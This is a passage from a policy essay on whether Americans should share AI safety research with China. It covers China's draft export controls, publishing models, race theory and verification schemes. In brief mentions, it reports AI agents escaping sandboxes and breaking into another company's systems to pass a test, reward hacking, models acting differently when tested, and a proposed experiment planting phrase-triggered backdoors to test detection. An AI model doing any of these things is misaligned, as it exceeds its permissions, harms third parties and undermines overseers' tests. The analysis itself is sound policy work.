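These controls would not cover most alignment research, because the ministries exempted technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Safe RLHF, for example, is public, and it also does not concern models of 2 trillion parameters. An American who reads Chinese alignment papers today would notice no change if the ministries adopted the draft as it stands.

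The exemption is less clear about work that a researcher is about to publish. In the announcement, it applies to technology that has *already* become public. A new detector or model becomes public with its first release, so officials could treat that release as either an export or exempt, depending on how strictly they read the rule.

The ministry proposes an "automatic licence" for releasing restricted technology as open source. The same treatment would cover joint research that uses foreign resources and participation in setting international standards, both of which could help a Chinese and an American laboratory work together on safety. The ministry did not include safety research or testing among its examples. According to Akin, only restricted technology would qualify, so a new system on the prohibited list could not get an automatic licence.

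Nobody yet knows how automatic the licence would be. The ministry said that exports could in practice go ahead as soon as the exporter reported them. Colville notes that no procedure exists for automatic technology licences. China has had automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days. A wait that long would only be a nuisance for an open-source developer. Colville concludes that the government mainly wants to monitor releases but has also gained the means to delay or block them.

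The registration system provides a little evidence. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that helps models run more cheaply. Colville thought it might need a licence under the draft because it speeds up a DeepSeek model that ranked first for usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. IT之家 reports that on October 22 a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, but did not name the products. If the account is accurate, two companies completed registration in under a week.

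That is encouraging, but the source is state-owned and the companies are among the country's best known. A small university group without a legal department might be more cautious, because it would have to decide for itself whether its work met the thresholds. Some groups may publish less than the rules allow, and foreign readers could not see the work that was never written up.

As ChinaTalk points out, the exemption also gives companies a reason to rush releases. Technology that is already public stays outside the controls, so a developer can avoid a licence by releasing a large model before the catalogue is final. A rushed release leaves less time for safety tests, and few Chinese companies publish such tests at launch.

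### After the consultation

The comment period ended on November 15 without an announcement of what the public had said. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, defended the proposal as a routine exercise of a sovereign right and repeated the exemption for published work, but gave no date for the final catalogue. In *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on December 1, the Korean law firm Yulchon still expected the final scope to follow the comments. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, described the text as a draft on December 3. Either firm may have written its note earlier, but there is no sign that the ministries had finished by then.

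The registration duty is in force, but the controls and the easier treatment are still proposals. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies not to act as if they already had the automatic licences.

In late November, the Ministry of Commerce and seven other ministries and agencies issued a plan for trade in services that gives some idea of where policy is heading. 經濟通 reports that the plan encourages Chinese companies to sell cloud computing and large-model services abroad, provided they prevent technology from flowing out. This fits the export draft, which places fewer limits on foreigners using a model than on their obtaining it. China could follow both policies and still publish all its alignment papers, but it would be less open than Xi's slogan suggests.

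### Public good or diplomatic positioning?

One reading is that the proposals are sincere. Li Qiang said in 2025 that AI should be an international public good, and the best evidence that Chinese officials act on this idea is the exemption for papers and open-source work. The ministries could have used their security rule to control publication, but they chose to protect it, even though the same rule treats frontier models as strategic assets. ChinaTalk argues that openness has also cost Chinese companies revenue, because they released their models' weights.

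On this reading, the vagueness is to be expected in early diplomacy. The 2023 initiative contained principles, the 2025 plan listed shared testing and threat information, and an organisation with members existed by 2026. International bodies usually start with broad language, which may be easier for countries that disagree about politics to sign.

On another reading, the proposals are mainly about influence. Their audience is the developing world, where Beijing wants customers and votes, and it is easy to promise sharing when nobody has the job of doing it. AI Under Heaven describes the AI centre that China set up with ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group, as a showcase for Chinese products and standards and a base for private lobbying. Openness cost Chinese companies revenue but also won them users and recognition worldwide. Beijing has used the export list in a political dispute before. The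 Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business.

Both readings can be true, because a government can gain influence from a promise it means to keep. American companies also win customers and goodwill by publishing safety research, and that research is still useful. The two readings could be told apart by how Chinese officials behave when sharing means giving something up. In the two cases where there is evidence, they have held back. Companies report incidents to the state but need not tell the public, and the draft catalogue restricts good deepfake detectors along with attack tools.

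The evidence therefore supports the sincere reading fairly well for published research, which China has left open and which makes up most of what American alignment researchers could use. It better supports the sceptical reading for shared tests and threat information, where the offer is more than a year old and no ministry has taken responsibility for it. The ministries could easily change this by adding safety testing to the cases that get an automatic licence in the final catalogue. A Chinese laboratory could then send a foreign tester an unreleased detector or a set of training checkpoints, which would give the 2025 plan its first legal means of being carried out.

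## Does unequal benefit weaken the case for publishing without return?

An American laboratory that publishes an alignment method cannot count on getting anything comparable back. China's draft export rules would not restrict published papers, but no ministry there has taken responsibility for sharing test results, and few Chinese companies report how particular models behave. Americans could respond by sharing less. The argument for publishing anyway rests on self-interest. If an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans, they benefit from making it less likely, whether or not anyone in China shares research in return.

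The argument from self-interest applies only to harm that crosses borders. A Chinese chatbot that gives bad medical advice mostly harms people in China, so an American has little selfish reason to improve it. But an agent that leaves its sandbox can cause harm in other countries. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to pass a test, and an agent in Hangzhou could do the same to a company in California.

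### Locks for Soviet weapons

The usual precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a nuclear lock whose basic designs the United States gave to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. It blocks a launch or detonation until the operator enters a secret code. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races for risky technology, describes the sort of danger such locks address. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications would not stop them. He knew this raised the risk that someone down the chain of command would do something foolish and start a war. Locks on American weapons would not prevent a Soviet officer from doing the same.

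Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons the United States could share the designs. Both governments could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

Such sharing did not always work. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that a general description is enough to pass on a simple device, but a complex one needs hands-on know-how, which specialists share only when they have worked together long enough to trust each other. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, similarly argues that a history of contact helped cooperation with the Soviet Union,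 while the lack of one hindered it with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured sharing.

American policymakers also worried that if Pakistan's government had better control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to launch, so that the locks would increase the danger overall.

Most alignment papers resemble the early locks in that a competent stranger can follow them. A group at Peking University built Safe RLHF from American papers, models and data without the American researchers having to trust it. The know-how needed to make a method work on the largest models is probably closer to Ding's harder cases. The comparison is weakest where alignment research also makes models more capable, because a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

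### A condition for publishing

A simple model makes it easier to see what the disagreement is about. Publishing a safety method pays when

a × d × L > s

The four quantities are:

- a, the chance that the rival adopts the method;
- d, the fall in the probability of an accident if it does;
- L, the publisher's loss if the accident happens;
- s, the cost to the publisher of capability spillover, meaning whatever the rival gains in general ability from the same paper.

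Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5, d is 0.02, L is 1,000 and s is 4. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10, so publishing has a net value of 6. If the chance of adoption, a, is only 0.1, the expected gain falls to 2 and the publisher has a net loss of 2. The expected gain equals s when a is 0.2.

The condition does not depend on what the rival publishes. Let r be the value to Americans of Chinese safety research. If that research arrives whatever Americans do, publishing yields 10 − 4 + r and not publishing yields r. The difference is 6 however much China publishes. A return matters to the decision only if publishing causes it, and then it counts in favour of publishing. Unequal benefit therefore cannot, by itself, make a worthwhile publication a mistake.

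The condition also leaves out what American companies, universities and allied governments gain from the same paper, so it is too strict. But it treats the United States as one decision-maker, when a company usually decides whether to publish. A company that publishes may lose ground to its competitors, including American ones, while any reduction in the risk of disaster benefits everyone. So it may withhold a method that the country as a whole would be better off publishing.

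Nobody has good estimates of d or L for loss of control, and much of the dispute depends on them. If a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory would do 100 units of harm to the United States instead of 1,000, the gain in the first example falls from 10 to 1 and publishing is no longer worthwhile. Two people who agree about China's willingness to share can still disagree about publishing if one expects much worse accidents.

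### When the rival ignores the method

Chinese researchers have used American methods, data and models heavily, but Chinese companies disclose too little to show which safety methods go into their released models. It is therefore reasonable to worry that a is low, especially for methods that require money or computing power and bring no commercial benefit.

However, a rival that never reads the paper gains no capability from it, so it is odd that the example with a = 0.1 keeps spillover at 4 even though hardly anyone in China adopts the method. It is more realistic to write s as b × c, where b is the chance that the rival takes the useful part and c is the harm if it does. If c is 8, a b of 0.5 gives the original spillover of 4. If the rival ignores the paper almost entirely and b also falls to 0.1, spillover falls to 0.8, which is less than the expected gain of 2.

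Non-adoption is thus a problem mainly when it is selective. For example, a laboratory might take a training trick from a safety paper and leave out the limit on harmful answers. This is difficult with a method like RLHF, since the same training that makes a model follow instructions can make it refuse dangerous ones, though the developer still chooses which answers to reward.

Publishers also have some influence over a. They can make adoption more likely by releasing code, testing a method on Qwen or another Chinese open-weight model, and showing that it reduces performance only slightly. Demanding that China reciprocate would not make adoption more likely.

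### Capability spillover

Most critics of openness worry that safety research will spill over into capabilities, and RLHF is their standard example. Bucknall and colleagues call such spillovers "capability externalities" and distinguish two reasons to worry about them. Safety research might advance the most advanced capabilities in the world, which could be dangerous whoever has them, or it might help a rival catch up. Only the second reason concerns unequal benefit, while the first could be a reason not to do the research at all.

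RAND describes three ways in which safety work can help a rival. First, a rival can use some methods directly for its own ends. RLHF can teach a model to uphold Communist Party ideology as easily as to respect freedom and equality, and the Minzu University project shows that this concern is not just theoretical. Second, a developer can repurpose a safety tool, for instance by training a model on a test designed to measure its skill at cyberattacks. Third, safety research can produce insights that apply elsewhere. Discoveries in mechanistic interpretability have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese companies are because of American chip controls.

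In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used ordinary tests to give each of dozens of language models a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Several popular safety benchmarks, including ones for truthfulness and moral knowledge, largely measured general ability. Benchmarks for bias mostly did not, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge about weapons.

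These measurements are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models. They also compare test scores rather than the effects of research methods. Two scores can rise together because larger models do better on both, which wouldn't show that a paper on truthfulness helps anyone build a larger model. But the paper did show that the label "safety" is a poor guide to how much research will spill over. Work on detecting deception or removing weapons knowledge should spill over less than work on making models follow instructions better.

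Spillover may matter more now than it did in 2024. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then improve it through post-training, which includes learning from feedback and practice on tasks. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. Most alignment methods belong to this stage. A good remedy for reward hacking, for example, improves safety because it stops agents from cheating, and it is commercially valuable because an agent that can't cheat has to learn the task. Americans benefit from spillover here too, since DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have both published on reward hacking.

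RAND accepts that there is some truth in the reply that China's skilled researchers will find most of the same techniques anyway, but notes that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. The reply also applies to the benefits of publishing. If Chinese researchers would have found a method in six months, publishing it brings forward both its safety benefit and its spillover by only six months. The reply therefore favours publication only if they would be slower to find the safety benefits than the performance gains. That is plausible, because leading Chinese companies treat safety largely as a matter of compliance and have strong incentives to improve performance.

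The other two risks that Bucknall and colleagues discuss apply less to publication than to joint work. A partner who helps build shared software could hide a backdoor in it, but a reader of a paper could not. Publication could still expose sensitive information, such as the questions used to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but a developer can publish the result without the questions.

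### Relative gains

One school of international relations does hold that unequal benefit matters in itself. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that no government can be sure a partner today will not be an enemy later. States therefore care about how much their partners gain as well as how much they gain themselves. He expressed this as

U = V − k(W − V)

V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state minds the difference. When k is zero, the state considers only its own gain.

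In the first example above, the United States gained 6 by publishing. Suppose that China gains 15 because it avoids accidents on its own soil and obtains a more capable model. If the United States subtracts k for each unit by which China's gain exceeds its own, publishing is worth 6 − 9k to it. That is 1.5 if k is 0.5, but −3 if k is 1. A government should keep the method to itself if its k is greater than two-thirds.

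This is a coherent reason for withholding safety research, but it can easily lead to counting the same harm twice. The cost to Americans of a stronger rival is already in s. The rest of China's gain is mostly damage that China avoids. An American official who counted that against publishing would have to regard a Chinese disaster as an advantage, even though the argument for publishing assumes that the disaster would also hurt Americans. Some strategists might accept this if the accident harmed China far more than the United States. It is harder to accept for the worst accidents, which would harm everyone.

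Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), showing that concern about relative gains seriously hinders cooperation mainly when there are two states and each cares about little except the gap between them. With more states, it matters less, since a state that refuses to cooperate with one rival may fall behind others that do cooperate. A published paper has readers in many countries, so the usual case for American openness is closer to Snidal's situation with many states. But many people in Washington see AI as a contest between two countries, the situation where he thought Grieco's argument was strongest.

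### What the publisher gives up by going first

A laboratory that has published a method can no longer offer it in a negotiation. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. A leader that has already published those discoveries has less to offer in this kind of bargain.

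This objection is sound for some kinds of knowledge, but safety methods are hard to bargain with. If China has little interest in a method, threatening to withhold it gives the United States no leverage. If China would adopt it readily, then a is high, and waiting leaves Americans exposed to accidents the method would have prevented. If a year's delay halves the net benefit of 6 in the first example, withholding makes sense only if the value of the concession it might win, multiplied by the chance of winning it, is more than 3.

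An American offer to withhold an alignment method would also support a suspicion that already exists in Beijing. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. She argues that negotiators should keep AI safety apart from tariffs and chip sales, and that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She is writing about talks between governments, but her point applies at least as well to research that scientists would otherwise publish without return.

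### Does safety knowledge make racers bolder?

The simple condition assumes that a rival who adopts a safety method becomes less likely to cause an accident. Some formal models of technology races give reasons to doubt this. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best known of these models, though its most surprising result concerns a different kind of knowledge.

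In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a precaution of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

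The three authors worked out how much precaution the teams would take if each made the best response to the others. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 2.

| What the teams know about capability | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

With these numbers, disaster becomes more likely as the teams learn more about capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how close the second team is and takes only as much precaution as its lead allows, which is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In some other cases, with low enmity and a small µ, public knowledge is safer than private.

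This is not an argument against publishing alignment research. The dangerous information is about capabilities, and an alignment method reveals little about how close its author is to building a powerful system. A system card reveals more because it may include scores on cyberattacks or biology. The model applies to those scores if it applies anywhere, but companies already advertise much of the same information when they launch a product. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could build trust and reduce enmity, and less enmity always lowers the danger in their model.

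Even information about capabilities can make a race safer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that choose between a technology's safety and its performance. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. But they explain that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. An American who overestimates Chinese progress for lack of information could do as much harm as one who learns the truth.

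Stafford, Trager and Dafoe address safety knowledge directly. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology. At each stage, a state can wait, use a modest version that it understands well, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. Better safety knowledge makes any given version less dangerous, but it also makes the powerful version more tempting, an effect called risk compensation.

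Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's modest system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and its powerful one a 10 percent chance. The rival considers 10 percent too dangerous and uses the modest system. An American paper then shows how to halve both risks. The rival accepts a 5 percent risk and switches to the powerful system. The chance of disaster has risen from 2 to 5 percent, so d is −0.03. With a at 0.5 and L at 1,000, publishing leaves the United States worse off by 15, even if there is no spillover. If the paper had cut the powerful system's risk to 1 percent, the chance of disaster would have fallen despite the switch.

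Stafford and colleagues find that this reversal is more likely when enmity is low. A bitter rival may already be using the powerful version. If so, the same paper cuts its risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, and d is 0.05. Safety insights are therefore more likely to reduce the danger between enemies than between friendly competitors. People who distrust China most are often the most doubtful about publishing, but on this point their view of China strengthens the case for it. Enmity still makes the race more dangerous overall.

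The same model complicates the objection about spillover. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when two states are highly hostile, a fairly capable state that is behind will cut corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. In that situation a little spillover could make everyone safer, and s could be negative. When hostility is moderate or the weaker state is far behind, it doesn't cut corners like this, and catching up raises the shared risk. Whether the United States and China are closer to the first case or the second is a matter of judgement, and the answer may change as Chinese models improve.

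Some of this behaviour appears in people as well as in mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race responded to their opponent's last move and to whether they were ahead or behind. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This supports the worry about desperate laggards, but the experiment did not test what happens when one player gives another a safety method, and its participants had far less at stake than a government or company would. The paper concludes that governance may need to make safe development viable under competitive pressure. A published method that makes careful development easier might help.

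RAND compares safety techniques to a car's "seatbelts and brakes", which might help Chinese organisations drive faster if shared, and adds that more reliable systems would be more attractive for military use. How much risk compensation would occur in AI is unknown. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore the question, starting from a scenario in which safety researchers have told every relevant company and government how to align many AI systems cheaply. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without thought about how people use and govern it. It still considers such research extremely important and does not recommend secrecy.

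Risk compensation occurs only when a developer is holding back out of caution. Chinese companies have been releasing models close to the best they can build, often without publishing safety results. They seem to be limited more by a shortage of chips than by fear of accidents. If so, a better safety method would give them little reason to take further risks. The effect could be larger in the armed forces, where commanders may refuse to rely on a system they can't control. RAND's concern about military use is therefore more serious, though it applies mainly to methods that make a system dependable and hardly at all to tests that reveal its faults.

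### How large should the American lead be?

The argument about spillover became more urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that if democracies slow AI development by more than their lead over authoritarian states allows, projects connected to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible", to leave room for caution.

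A paper that helps China catch up could make American laboratories less careful, which is a safety argument for protecting the lead. Armstrong's model offers some support for it. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader takes half the possible precautions and has a 50 percent chance of disaster. If spillover cuts the lead to 0.4, the chance rises to 60 percent. The simple condition leaves out this effect unless s includes it.

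The model also sets a limit on how large a lead is useful, which Amodei's phrase does not. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, e, the leader takes every precaution, and a larger lead makes no difference. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 would halve the lead required. Nobody can measure the lead or the enmity in real life, but the model does define, in principle, how large a lead is enough.

Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should tighten export controls and stop rivals from training on the outputs of American models, so that it would feel safer about slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, no one had a clear answer. In her essay for ChinaTalk, she argues that the aim of getting ahead is open-ended because it rests more on anxiety than on evidence. She notes that Chinese models have consistently lagged American ones over the past year,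 yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

Her analysis is fairly persuasive about capability. She thinks China's main constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory, and that its engineers and electricity can't make up for the shortage soon. If she is right, withholding alignment papers would do little to preserve the lead, because most of them wouldn't ease that shortage. The exception is research that lets a developer do more with fewer chips, such as the interpretability findings that led to more efficient models.

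Another RAND report models the choice of whether to accelerate towards artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across most tasks. It weighs the advantage of being first against shared risks such as losing control of the system, and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. A publisher who accepts this should expect Chinese laboratories to keep building more powerful systems, with or without American safety research.

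Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rejects the focus on leads from the opposite direction. In *Red Lines* (2026), he argues that the United States should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, because a system that can run a cyberattack on its own is a threat even if an American system is better. He thinks rankings make Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He also sees Chinese AI governance as a tool of political control, which differs from safety as Westerners understand it.

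Remler's report cites evidence that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Any Americans exposed to these agents would benefit if DeepSeek adopted better defences. But Remler also finds that Chinese models are becoming more closely aligned with the Party, and a method that makes a model obey its developers would help with that too. His findings therefore make a much stronger case for publishing defences against agent hijacking than for publishing general methods of shaping a model's values.

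RAND comes closest to recommending restraint. In January 2025 it suggested that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer, and that American officials could instead discuss risk management, red lines and incident reporting with China. This advice is mainly about official engagement. RAND does not ask university researchers to stop posting papers, and it identifies incident reporting as an area where Americans could learn from China.

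Thorbecke wants each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects self-interest to drive both sides' calculations about safety. Publishing fits that approach because an American company that reports how its agents escaped gives Chinese developers a reason to check their own agents.

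Supporters of an American lead could still accept most of this. Amodei's company publishes system cards and alignment research, and the measures Qian heard proposed in Washington concern chips and model outputs. The goal of a lead "as large as possible" becomes a problem when people apply it to each decision separately, because almost any useful paper helps a rival a little. If no lead is ever sufficient, s always outweighs the reduction in accidents, however dangerous the accidents are, and even a paper on how to switch off a runaway agent would have to be withheld.

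## Could safety research be exchanged on condition of a return?

Published papers are available to everyone, so they cannot be traded. But laboratories and governments also hold things that they can give to one partner and refuse to another, such as unpublished test results, incident reports, places in a joint experiment and access to a model. A country that wanted equal benefit could ask for something of similar value in return for any of these.

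### What each side could check

Such a bargain lasts only if each side can tell whether the other has kept its part.

| Item | How the other side could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished test results | Repeat some of the tests on the same model | Tests that the developer ran and left out |
| Incident reports | Compare them with reports from victims and security firms | Incidents that stayed inside a company |
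| Joint experiment | Watch, since both teams are present | A flaw hidden in shared software |
| Access to a model | Use it | Differences from the version that customers use |

Incident reports are the hardest to check. If Chinese officials reported nothing for a year, their American counterparts couldn't tell whether Chinese AI agents had behaved well or their developers had failed to report incidents. In a joint experiment, both teams see the results together, and either can withdraw if the other stops contributing.

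Suppose that two laboratories swap unpublished test results every six months, and that each will stop for good if it catches the other hiding something. A laboratory does better to be honest when

p × N × v > g

Here p is the chance that the other side discovers a hidden result, N is the number of further rounds the laboratory can expect, v is what each round is worth to it, and g is what it gains by hiding the result.

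In an invented example, each round of exchange is worth 2 to a laboratory and concealment is worth 3. If there is an 80 percent chance after each round that politics will allow another, the laboratory can expect 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 more rounds, worth 8. If concealment were certain to be discovered, the laboratory would lose all of this, so it stays honest. If the chance of discovery is only 25 percent, the expected loss falls to 2 and concealment is the better choice. Concealment is also the better choice when discovery is certain but the chance of another round is only 50 percent, because the laboratory then expects just one more round, worth 2. Unlike publication, a conditional exchange therefore needs both good checking and fairly steady politics.

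### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues compared areas of safety research by four risks a government would take in working on them with a rival: advancing the world's most capable models, helping the rival catch up, exposing sensitive information (such as the defences of a power grid) and giving the rival a chance to do harm.

They then rated four areas in which governments or scientists had proposed or begun cooperation.

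| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

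These ratings are the judgements of the researchers, who did not try to estimate the benefits of each area. Two of the researchers, including a lead author, work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS dialogues and so has an interest in cooperation.

Verification methods confirm an existing claim about an AI system or its hardware. For example, an inspector might confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model. This reveals little, because the parties can agree in advance on what the inspector will learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

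Some risk remains, since an inspector in a data centre might notice how its owner protects it, and a partner who helped write the checking software could leave a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. The suggested safeguards are checks that don't depend on the details of the hardware, and open-source software with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

Verification methods are still immature. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work for language models or complex agents, and work on verifying the use of computing power has barely begun. Verification is therefore a good subject for joint research, but it is not ready to be used to enforce a bargain.

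Shared protocols are written procedures, such as rules for storing model weights securely or a common definition of an AI incident. They appear to be the safest area because they mostly codify what all parties already know. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese organisations that promoted certain telecommunications standards internationally and then enforced them on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse the exception.

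Infrastructure, which includes software and computing clusters for safety research, is riskier because a partner could use it to build dangerous systems. Sharing a cluster would at least make such misuse easier to notice. Evaluations are risky because testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and the methods they find can also improve the model. Telling language models to "think step by step" was once such a method, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models. Tests for biological or cyber abilities can also contain expert knowledge that a government wants to protect.

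This ranking is a problem for an equal exchange of knowledge. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that either side doesn't know, so neither would learn much from trading them. Evaluations are riskier because they contain more that is new. Verification is the most useful of the four for a conditional bargain, since better methods would raise the chance of catching a partner who cheats, whatever the two sides were exchanging.

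### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States put off ratifying it, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately from abroad. Those measurements relied on seismic waves, whose strength depends on the surrounding rock as well as the size of the explosion. The Reagan administration wanted to measure the explosions on site instead, with a cable buried close to the device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

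In 1988 the two governments tried out their methods together.

1. On August 17, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion at the Nevada test site.
2. On September 14, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan.
3. Negotiators used what both teams had learned to write new rules on when one country could send people to measure the other's tests.
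4. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed those rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping progress on arms control agreements. It was an unusually clear case of specific reciprocity. Each side admitted the other's scientists to one of its tests, and the tests were four weeks apart, so nobody had to argue over whether the two visits were of equal value. The visitors could measure the size of the explosion without learning how the device worked.

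An AI version could use small open-weight models. Each country's laboratory would make ten copies of a model and train five of them, chosen in secret, to misbehave when a prompt contained a certain phrase. The other laboratory would know there were five and try to identify them. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, so a laboratory that found all five would almost certainly have a method that worked. Neither side would reveal anything about its best models, and both would learn how well their methods detected hidden behaviour.

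The comparison has limits. Alignment has no equivalent to the size of an explosion, which is a single physical quantity with a legal limit. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them, which a bomb can't do. In 1988 Washington and Moscow already had a treaty to verify, though it had taken them 14 years to get that far, while Washington and Beijing have no treaty on AI.

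### Recognising each other's test results

Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and China's 2025 action plan have called for mutual recognition of evaluation results. Such recognition would be conditional by nature, because a developer saves the cost of a second test abroad only if the other country accepts the first. Developers in both countries could gain, so companies may find it more persuasive than a general appeal to cooperate.

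Recognition could start with less sensitive tests. Bucknall and colleagues argue that rivals can work on evaluations of false or biased content without disclosing specialist secrets. They also note that testing a model in several languages requires people who know those languages and cultures well. Chinese testers could check how an American model handles harmful requests in Mandarin, while Americans did the same for a Chinese model in English. Each side would provide skilled work that the other might struggle to match.

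Accepting a foreign score on biological or cyber risk would be much harder. A low score can mean that a model is harmless or that its testers did not try hard enough, and showing how hard they tried means revealing their techniques. Secure computing environments might help, as Bucknall and colleagues mention early evidence that such environments can keep test questions private. But accepting a score that nobody else can examine requires trust, which the two governments lack.

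### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have so far exchanged views more than research findings. AI first became a summit topic in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. In May 2024, officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva and planned more. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not commit either side to inspections, and it is hard to see how either could check what software the other's commanders use.

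Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to a government dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, the leaders wanted a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", words that both governments have since used often. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned talks as the first on AI under Trump, more than two years after Geneva.

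Those talks were part of a trade negotiation, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing "in November". The statements are otherwise almost identical, and neither mentions research, testing or what each side would provide.

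The leaders' remarks that week suggested limited ambitions. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), while Xi called for keeping it under human control. Foreign minister Wang Yi said they had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

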